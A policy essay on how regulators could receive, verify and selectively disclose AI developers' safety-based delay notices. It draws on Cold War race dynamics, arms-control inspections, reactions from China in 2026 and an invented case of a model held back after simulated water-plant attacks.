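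Credible information about a rival's progress can slow a race or speed it up, as Cold War weapons and space programmes illustrate. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. The United States rushed to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Accurate, credible information might have prevented some of that rush. In contrast, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed convincingly that the Soviets were slightly ahead. The United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later.

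These cases show that both reactions happen, but they do not test the model, since the researchers chose them as illustrations. Some also fit the model loosely. For example, the researchers use South Africa's secret nuclear programme as a case with a small gap between competitors, but the superpowers had built nuclear weapons decades earlier.

The leading AI developers seem closer to the Sputnik case. OpenAI matched Claude Mythos Preview's results on cybersecurity tests within weeks, so a competitor may infer from a notice that it has nearly caught up. The race may also be growing more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues link decisiveness to confidence about how effort turns into progress, and note that early estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily. If AI can reliably speed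 up its own development, a small lead could grow quickly and matter more.

### How a rival might respond to a notice

Rivals can learn from a delay notice that a developer may have a powerful AI system and that the developer is holding it back. They could respond to either piece of news, but neither model combines the two.

Rivals and foreign states that learn of a withheld model might try to catch up. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes companies responding to a competitor's breakthrough by releasing their own models sooner and cutting planned safety tests short. Even a brief notice can prove that a capability is possible, which makes it easier to justify spending money on it. The French fission paper had this effect on officials in Britain and Germany.

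The same notice could warn rivals about a real hazard, so that they run the test the withheld model failed on their own similar models before releasing them. The warning helps the public even if the rivals have no interest in slowing down.

Rivals might also feel safe enough to slow down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing has a lower expected benefit when opponents are not racing, partly because a decisive advantage is less certain than many assume. In its analysis, racing is not the best response to everything an opponent might do. The atomic bomb project shows what happens without such reassurance. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, as saying that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

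A rival's most likely response depends partly on how nervous it already is. Suppose the earlier rival, with its 20% estimate, starts a rushed programme whenever its estimate exceeds 50%. If notices are secret, it never rushes. If they are public, it rushes in the 18 of every 100 cases where it sees a notice. A more nervous rival, which rushes whenever its estimate exceeds 15%, would always rush under secrecy, because its estimate stays at 20%. Public notices would let it relax in the 82 cases where the laboratory stays silent. Officials deciding whether to publish notices would therefore need to know how worried the other side already was.

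The calculation also assumes that a rival responds only to capability. But a nervous rival might slow down in response to a notice if it believed the other developer had stopped.

### Why an unverified notice is weak evidence

A developer can announce that its model is dangerously capable without proving it. The announcement may impress investors, and a false one may be hard to disprove if nobody outside the company can use the model. In the earlier example, only 5% of laboratories without the capability filed notices. If 40% of them did so for publicity, a notice would raise the rival's estimate from 20% to 30%. If an independent evaluator checked the claims and reduced the share of these laboratories filing notices to 1%, a notice would raise the estimate to 95%.

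A developer's promise to hold back a model needs to be verified separately from its claim about what the model can do. An evaluator might confirm that a model can break into networks but not check whether the developer is still using it to train a successor. A rival that believes the capability claim but doubts the promised delay has a strong reason to speed up, so a notice with only the capability verified could be worse than no notice.

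A developer's safety reason for a delay is more believable if the developer gives up something that a dishonest one would not, such as months of sales. But outsiders cannot always tell how much a developer is giving up. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its training delay in November 2026, so the announcement may have benefited the company even if the delay was sincere. Independent checks would be better evidence, but the people doing them might learn too much.

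### Inspections that reveal too much

States that negotiate limits on weapons also risk revealing too much to rivals. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse unrestricted inspections because inspectors may learn things that would help an enemy attack. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain why arms control agreements are uncommon, they point out, since a state could ease that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

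In their model, inspections under an agreement must be good enough at catching cheating that the inspected state has a reason to comply. They must also reveal little enough that the other state would not use the information to attack or build up its own forces. Suppose inspections need at least a 60% chance of catching a violation to deter cheating. If they reveal too much only once that chance reaches 80%, the states can agree on a level in between. If they already reveal too much at 50%, no level works, even though both states would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

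The starkest case Coe and Vaynman describe is Iraq, which had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never convinced other governments that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the war in 2003. Those governments wrongly inferred from Iraq's secrecy that it had weapons, although Flerov had been right to infer a bomb programme from secrecy.

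States did better when they limited things that were easy to check. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Later, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections under a treaty on medium-range missiles once both thought the inspections posed only a small risk to their other secrets. Coe and Vaynman also note that a ban on producing nuclear fuel for weapons is easier to inspect than a ban on assembling it into a bomb, because production needs large facilities and assembly could happen at many military bases.

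Applied to AI, their argument suggests verifying simple facts about a delay. An inspector could check, perhaps from power records, whether a group of computers had stopped a large training run, without seeing the model. Checking whether the model was dangerous would require access to it, and perhaps to its weights and training methods, the secrets a competitor or foreign government would most like to steal.

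Even the simpler check could fail if the developer used computers the inspector did not know about. Software is also easier to hide than a warship. A neutral evaluator could reduce the risk by telling the rival only whether the developer had complied, as long as both sides trusted it. Two American companies could arrange this more easily than the United States and China could.

### How China reacted to the slowdown talk in 2026

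Chinese reactions offer some evidence of how foreign readers interpret calls for restraint. In June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D* (2026) examined the Anthropic Institute's essay on slowing or pausing AI development. The essay was published on June 4, three days after Anthropic confidentially filed for its share offering. The Fudan analysts thought that the essay's figures about AI speeding up research also advertised the company's technical lead to investors. They called Anthropic's own willingness to slow down vague, and noted that the company released Fable 5 five days after the essay.

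They also doubted that anyone could verify a pause, because companies could claim to have slowed down while still improving models internally. They therefore took the essay as evidence that Anthropic was strong, but gave little weight to its offer of restraint. The analysis is one university centre's opinion and does not show what the Chinese government believed.

A government restriction drew a more hostile response. The Commerce Department's June order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, a commentary in the state-run China Daily, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared the order to Cold War tactics. Officials had cited national security, but Wang and Zhang saw it as Washington's attempt to tighten its control of advanced AI.

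Two days after Amodei published his September essay, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In the reported remarks, Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. The state-run Global Times was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook".

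*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the newspaper also interviewed three Chinese researchers. One, Xiang Ligang, complained that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while trying to slow it down with restrictions on chips, computing power and models. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

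Stan also quotes China's commerce ministry as calling the essay further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". But ABC News reports that the ministry was responding to American accusations that Chinese companies had copied capabilities from US models, so the ministry may not have been discussing the essay.

We can infer little from these reactions about how China would respond to a plain delay notice, because Amodei combined the proposed slowdown with a call for continued limits on chip sales to China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that Beijing would naturally wonder what cooperation on safety meant if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. China might respond differently to a notice that only described a hazard.

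Predictions about what China would do are more speculative. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) suggests that a country gaining on its rivals is unlikely to agree to slow down. It also notes that Beijing launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 founding members and without the United States, Britain or the EU. The organization is evidence that China wants its own forum for AI governance, but it doesn't show whether China would accept limits negotiated there.

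Chinese experts and officials have also shown signs of concern about AI safety. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the American research institute MIRI, cites official plans for AI governance and a Chinese expert's warning about "existential risks" from models that deceive people. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. Zhipu AI's decision to hold back the GLM-5.3 weights temporarily shows that a Chinese developer can choose to wait, but no published evidence ties that decision to American restraint.

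## A delay notice with different access for different readers

A regulator that receives a delay notice could share different parts of it with different readers instead of sealing or publishing the whole notice. It could give customers the dates, warn the developer's rivals about the hazard and let a few researchers check the evidence.

The Schiff-Banks bill is close to full secrecy because it would seal every notice of a coordinated delay. *AI 2040*, a plan by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and many co-authors, is close to full openness. Lawfare's introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo describes a scenario in which the United States and China adopt "tremendous transparency" about AI research to prevent a race.

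### Designs between secrecy and publication

Companies that register joint research under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act already submit a sealed filing with a public outline. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose stricter rules for records of AI companies' decisions. Anything withheld from the public would need a stated reason and time limit, and the existence of every record would be public even when its contents were secret.

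An independent recipient can make companies more willing to report. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA partly because NASA cannot punish them. An AI developer might similarly prefer a body with no use for the dangerous capability, which would rule out the NSA. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls for Congress to create a new expert agency instead of relying on laws written for other industries. Such an agency could receive the notices, but it would need some power to punish companies that did not file, which could make companies less candid.

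Aggregate reports, like the ones California will publish, could identify companies when only a few file. A regulator could publish ranges instead of exact numbers. American companies already report secret surveillance demands this way. A company may say, for example, that it received between 0 and 499 national security letters in six months. A range such as "between 0 and 2 models held back" would protect developers well, but legislators could not tell from it whether delays were becoming more common.

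Automatic release is used in banking as well as for software flaws. Banks might avoid borrowing from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, if their customers would take it as a sign of trouble. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Fed publishes the borrowers' names and the amounts about two years after it lends. Two years would be too long for most AI notices, since rivals matched Claude Mythos Preview's cyber abilities within months.

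Cleared researchers can examine evidence that the public cannot see. Anthropic chose the METR staff who work in its offices, but under the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 a national authority vets researchers who want data from the largest online platforms. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. If a platform objects that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, the authority rules on the objection.

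Finally, a developer could publish a cryptographic commitment, a code that later proves what the notice said, like the hashes Anthropic publishes for undisclosed software flaws. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described the technique in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). A rival could guess the contents of a short notice by writing out every likely version, calculating each code and looking for a match. Adding a long random number to the text prevents this, as long as the developer keeps the number secret until release. A separate code for each item in the notice would let the developer reveal the dates while keeping the failed test secret.

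A dishonest developer could commit to two notices, one citing biological risk and one citing cyber risk, and later reveal whichever was more convenient. A public register that accepted only one notice per model would make this harder.

### How legislators get confidential information

By statute, FOIA "is not authority to withhold information from Congress". The Justice Department applies this to each chamber and its committees, but treats a member who requests records individually like any other requester. A committee can also subpoena an agency or a developer. The majority party usually controls subpoenas, so committees may demand more from the Trump administration after Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects the change in control to shape the coming year's AI rules.

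A subpoena can take years to produce testimony if the executive branch resists. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed former White House counsel Donald McGahn in April 2019 and did not get to question him until June 2021. A notice with a 90-day secrecy limit would have become public long before then.

When a covert action is exceptionally sensitive, the law allows the President to brief only eight members of Congress: the two parties' leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee.

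Such a briefing can leave a legislator informed but unable to do much. On July 17, 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a White House briefing on secret surveillance programmes, including the NSA's warrantless monitoring of communications. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney that day, he said he could not consult staff or a lawyer and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities".

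Rockefeller kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms and released it in December 2005, after The New York Times exposed the warrantless monitoring. Like a cryptographic commitment, the sealed copy helped show what he had written in 2003, but it had not changed the programme. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chair, replied that a senator had other ways to pursue such concerns. That may be true, but Rockefeller could not have explained the problem to most of the colleagues whose votes might have solved it.

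The US Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971 when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The House or Senate can still punish its own members for disclosing secrets.

A delay notice would usually contain company secrets rather than classified information, so Congress could avoid some of these restrictions. It could let technically trained committee staff read the notices, and let members say publicly that they objected to a delay without revealing why. If officials classified the evidence, members could end up in Rockefeller's position.

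### Proposals from 2026

Rosenbacke and colleagues first ask each laboratory to publish a "governance map" that identifies who can halt training or a release, who can override that person, and who must hear about the override. A good answer would include a named decision-maker, the date the arrangement began, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A laboratory that had never used or tested a stop would have to say so.

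A company could do this immediately and on its own, because the map describes its management rather than its models. Later, a contract would give an outside supervisor the power to halt certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level. All participating laboratories would pay into a common fund for the supervisor. Legislation would eventually replace the contract.

The map would make a delay notice more useful, because readers would know whom to question. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the map would also show people where to apply pressure. Their evidence is mostly analogies with older institutions, and they concede that the theories they cite do not show that the plan would work. Three of the four authors disclose that they develop tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

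The contract raises an antitrust problem. Its power to stop training and releases would take effect only once a set number of laboratories had signed. This condition reasonably protects the first company to join, but it resembles the pausing agreement that Felstead considers the riskiest form of coordination.

Hanley and Rao are more suspicious of the companies. They reject the antitrust exemption and propose a structure for safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". That could take a long time, since President Trump can still veto whatever the new Congress passes. A delay notice sent to a public body needs no exemption, so it fits their position.

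Amodei's November essay comes closest to proposing confidential notices. As Parekh summarises it, companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when they started training it or using it internally. They would disclose serious incidents and give the sensitive details to independent evaluators or regulators. The government could block a training run as well as a release, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions.

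If regulators received these assessments, they would know about a model before its developer shelved it and could ask why it was never released. California's law does not give officials this early knowledge. But the plan, as Parekh describes it, would not require a company to report a decision to hold a model back unless that decision counted as a serious incident.

On the day Amodei published the essay, for example, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September, so the public learned of the pause about two months or more after it began. Sam Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman called for shared limits on AI capabilities, but Parekh notes that they specified no role for government and no enforcement.

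A voluntary agreement from September also relies on the companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. These measures could let more people inside a company question a delay, but they don't replace a notice to an outside authority.

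### Who sees what, and when

Suppose Congress required developers to file a notice within three days of deciding to hold back a model for safety. An AI regulator would get the whole notice immediately, because it would have to check the claim and might need to order more precautions. The table shows one way to divide access among everyone else. The delays run from the date of filing, and an independent panel could extend the 90-day ones.

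| Item | Antitrust agencies and congressional committees | Cleared researchers | Other developers | Public and investors | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a restraint exists | Immediate | Immediate | Delayed 7 days | Delayed 7 days | Overseers can start work at once. Everyone else learns together, which limits insider trading, and the regulator has a week to catch errors. |
| The parties | Immediate | Immediate | Delayed 7 days | Delayed 7 days | Enforcers and customers need names to spot a cartel. |
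| The model | Immediate | Immediate | Delayed 90 days | Delayed 90 days | Overseers must know what to examine, but a thief could use the name to choose a target. |
| The trigger | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate, without names | Delayed 90 days | Other developers may have the same problem. Early publication would alert attackers. |
| The evidence | Immediate, at a secure site | Immediate, at a secure site | None | None | Overseers and researchers must be able to test the claim. Rivals and attackers could copy the methods. |
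| The duration | Immediate | Immediate | Delayed 7 days | Delayed 7 days | Customers and investors need to plan, though rivals may time a launch around the date. |
| The conditions for lifting it | Immediate | Immediate | Delayed 90 days | Delayed 90 days | Researchers can judge whether they are too loose. Publishing them would reveal the trigger. |
| Who can lift it | Immediate | Immediate | Delayed 7 days | Delayed 7 days | A name tells people whom to question and reveals no capability. |

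Keeping the hazard separate from the company's name would protect better against thieves than against rivals. A developer that received a private warning about biological risk, then read within a week that a competitor was holding back a model, would probably connect the two. The regulator could send warnings in monthly batches to make this harder, but some developers would then learn of a danger weeks late.

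Foreign governments would see only what was public. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. Officials could use such a hotline to warn of an urgent hazard without naming a company, though a failed laboratory test might not count as an incident.

### An invented notice from filing to release

Harrow Labs, an invented developer, finishes a model called Kestrel in April 2027. In a simulated water plant, Kestrel takes control of the pumps without help in seven of ten attempts. Harrow had set a limit of two. On May 4 it notifies the regulator that it will hold Kestrel back until August 31.

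The antitrust agencies and two congressional committees receive their copies the same day. On May 6 the regulator advises every other developer to test its best models against industrial control systems, without mentioning Harrow. On May 11 it publishes this entry, with a cryptographic code for each sealed item:

> Harrow Labs is holding back one AI model for safety reasons until August 31, 2027. An outside inspector has confirmed that no customer has access to it. Ines Okafor, Harrow's head of safety, can lift the restraint. The regulator will publish more information on August 2.

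In June, three cleared researchers study the test records and find that in two of the seven successful attacks, Kestrel exploited a simulator bug that no real plant would have. They record the correction, but the delay remains justified because five successes out of ten is still too many.

In mid-July Harrow asks the regulator to keep the remaining details secret for another 90 days. Manufacturers have repaired only four of the 11 weaknesses that Kestrel used. One researcher objects that the general danger is already largely known, because a model anyone can download has now succeeded in four of ten attempts at similar attacks. The regulator's staff support Harrow's request.

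The decision belongs to a panel whose members work for neither the regulator nor an AI company. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar rule, under which only an independent body could extend an emergency stop. On July 28 the panel rejects most of Harrow's request. It orders the regulator to publish the model's name, the type of attack, both versions of the score and the release conditions on August 2, as planned. It lets the regulator withhold the unrepaired weaknesses for another 30 days. One member would have withheld everything, and the panel publishes that member's reasons.

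When the August details appear, anyone can use the codes to confirm that Harrow originally reported seven successes, so the company cannot claim that it always said five.

Harrow adds safeguards, and Kestrel fails all ten attempts in each of two new tests. Harrow releases the model on August 31. By September 1 manufacturers have repaired nine of the weaknesses, so the regulator publishes a general description of those nine. The panel allows a final 30 days for the other two. The working attack methods stay sealed, and the panel reviews them every year.

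The dispute was only about secrecy. If Kestrel had failed the new tests, Harrow could have extended the delay by filing a new end date, without anyone's permission.

### A safety claim that hides a cartel

Suppose Harrow and a competitor want to keep selling their older models, so they secretly agree to delay their new ones and cite invented safety problems. Researchers who can repeat the tests have a good chance of exposing the lie. Antitrust officials can compare the two notices and ask why the companies chose the same end date. Filing a notice would not give either company immunity, so customers who saw both names could still sue.

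Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said in April that officials wanted a strong American AI industry without unlawful information-sharing and collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). The regulator's warnings must therefore describe hazards and leave out rivals' plans, or the notice system could itself help companies coordinate. ProMarket raised the same concern about Project Glasswing.

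A real safety problem would make it easier for Harrow to hide other reasons for a delay. If Kestrel needed two weeks of repairs and Harrow waited four months, researchers could establish when the repairs worked, but not why Harrow kept waiting. Harrow could also set its limit so low that almost any model would fail. An independently written test would help, but officials would first have to agree on which scores were dangerous.

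### A leak

The design reduces the damage from a leak by keeping the most dangerous evidence at a secure site and giving most readers only part of the notice. The federal courts took similar precautions in January 2021, after an apparent breach of their electronic filing system. They told filers to deliver highly sensitive documents on paper or on a secure device, and stored those documents on computers with no network connection.

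The regulator would also need a plan for leaks. If a newspaper reported that Harrow had built a model that attacked water plants, rivals and investors might react to a garbled account. The regulator could then confirm the accurate parts, correct the rest and publish the hazard warning early.

No safeguard could make the information secret again. A regulator that held notices from every leading developer would also be a better target for spies than any one company's safety team. Some developers might reasonably prefer to keep the evidence on their own premises and let inspectors visit, though this would give them more opportunity to alter it. Filing a cryptographic hash of the evidence with the regulator on the first day would expose later changes.

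### A captured regulator

A regulator might come to serve the developers it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture. It could accept weak evidence, approve every request for secrecy or warn favoured companies early. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the August White House meeting had agreed to the unpublished review framework. Their agreement does not prove capture, but outsiders would have had difficulty detecting capture without seeing the framework.

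Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banking regulators are effective only because serious government penalties back them, and that the evaluators in Amodei's plan lack this support. Rosenbacke and colleagues agree that regulators need power, but show that power is not enough. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest measure before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. They also want the supervisor to record its decisions not to act, and to make staff wait before taking jobs at a laboratory.

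In the Harrow example, automatic release limits what a captured regulator can hide, and congressional staff and researchers can notice if the regulator ignores their findings. Antitrust agencies are another check, but they may not be reliable either. One expert surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wished for "more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better".

These checks are weaker if the regulator's staff, the researchers and the panel all come from the same small group of specialists. Most people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or might want to. The government could also misuse the system, for example by leaking a notice from a company it disliked.

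### Endless renewals

A release date does little good if officials can keep moving it. In 1992 Congress required the government to release its records on President Kennedy's assassination in full by October 2017, unless the President certified that disclosure would cause specific harm. Presidents Trump and Biden repeatedly postponed the release of some records, and the government released most of the remaining material only in March 2025.

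The Harrow design makes publication the default, gives the decision to people who did not ask for the secrecy, and requires a separate reason for each withheld item. Congress could also cap the total delay, for example at 180 days for everything except the technical evidence. The public register should show how many extensions a company has requested and received, because a long series would be suspicious even if each request sounded reasonable.

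A developer could try to restart the time limit by retraining Kestrel slightly and filing a notice for "Kestrel 2". The limit should therefore apply to the hazard, so that a new model with the same problem has the same deadline. Someone would have to decide whether two hazards were the same, which is fairly easy for a water-plant attack and much harder for a vague tendency to deceive.

The cap cannot sensibly apply to instructions for making a pathogen. The public would have to rely indefinitely on the researchers' and the panel's judgment about such evidence. Replacing some of the reviewers each year would at least bring in people who have no earlier decision to defend.

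None of these safeguards applies to a developer that never files a notice. The regulator could compare notices with lists of large training runs and ask about models that were neither released nor covered by a notice, and a protected employee could report such a model. But a company that suspected its model was dangerous could still avoid the duty to file by cancelling the test that might prove it, then describing the delay as a business decision.
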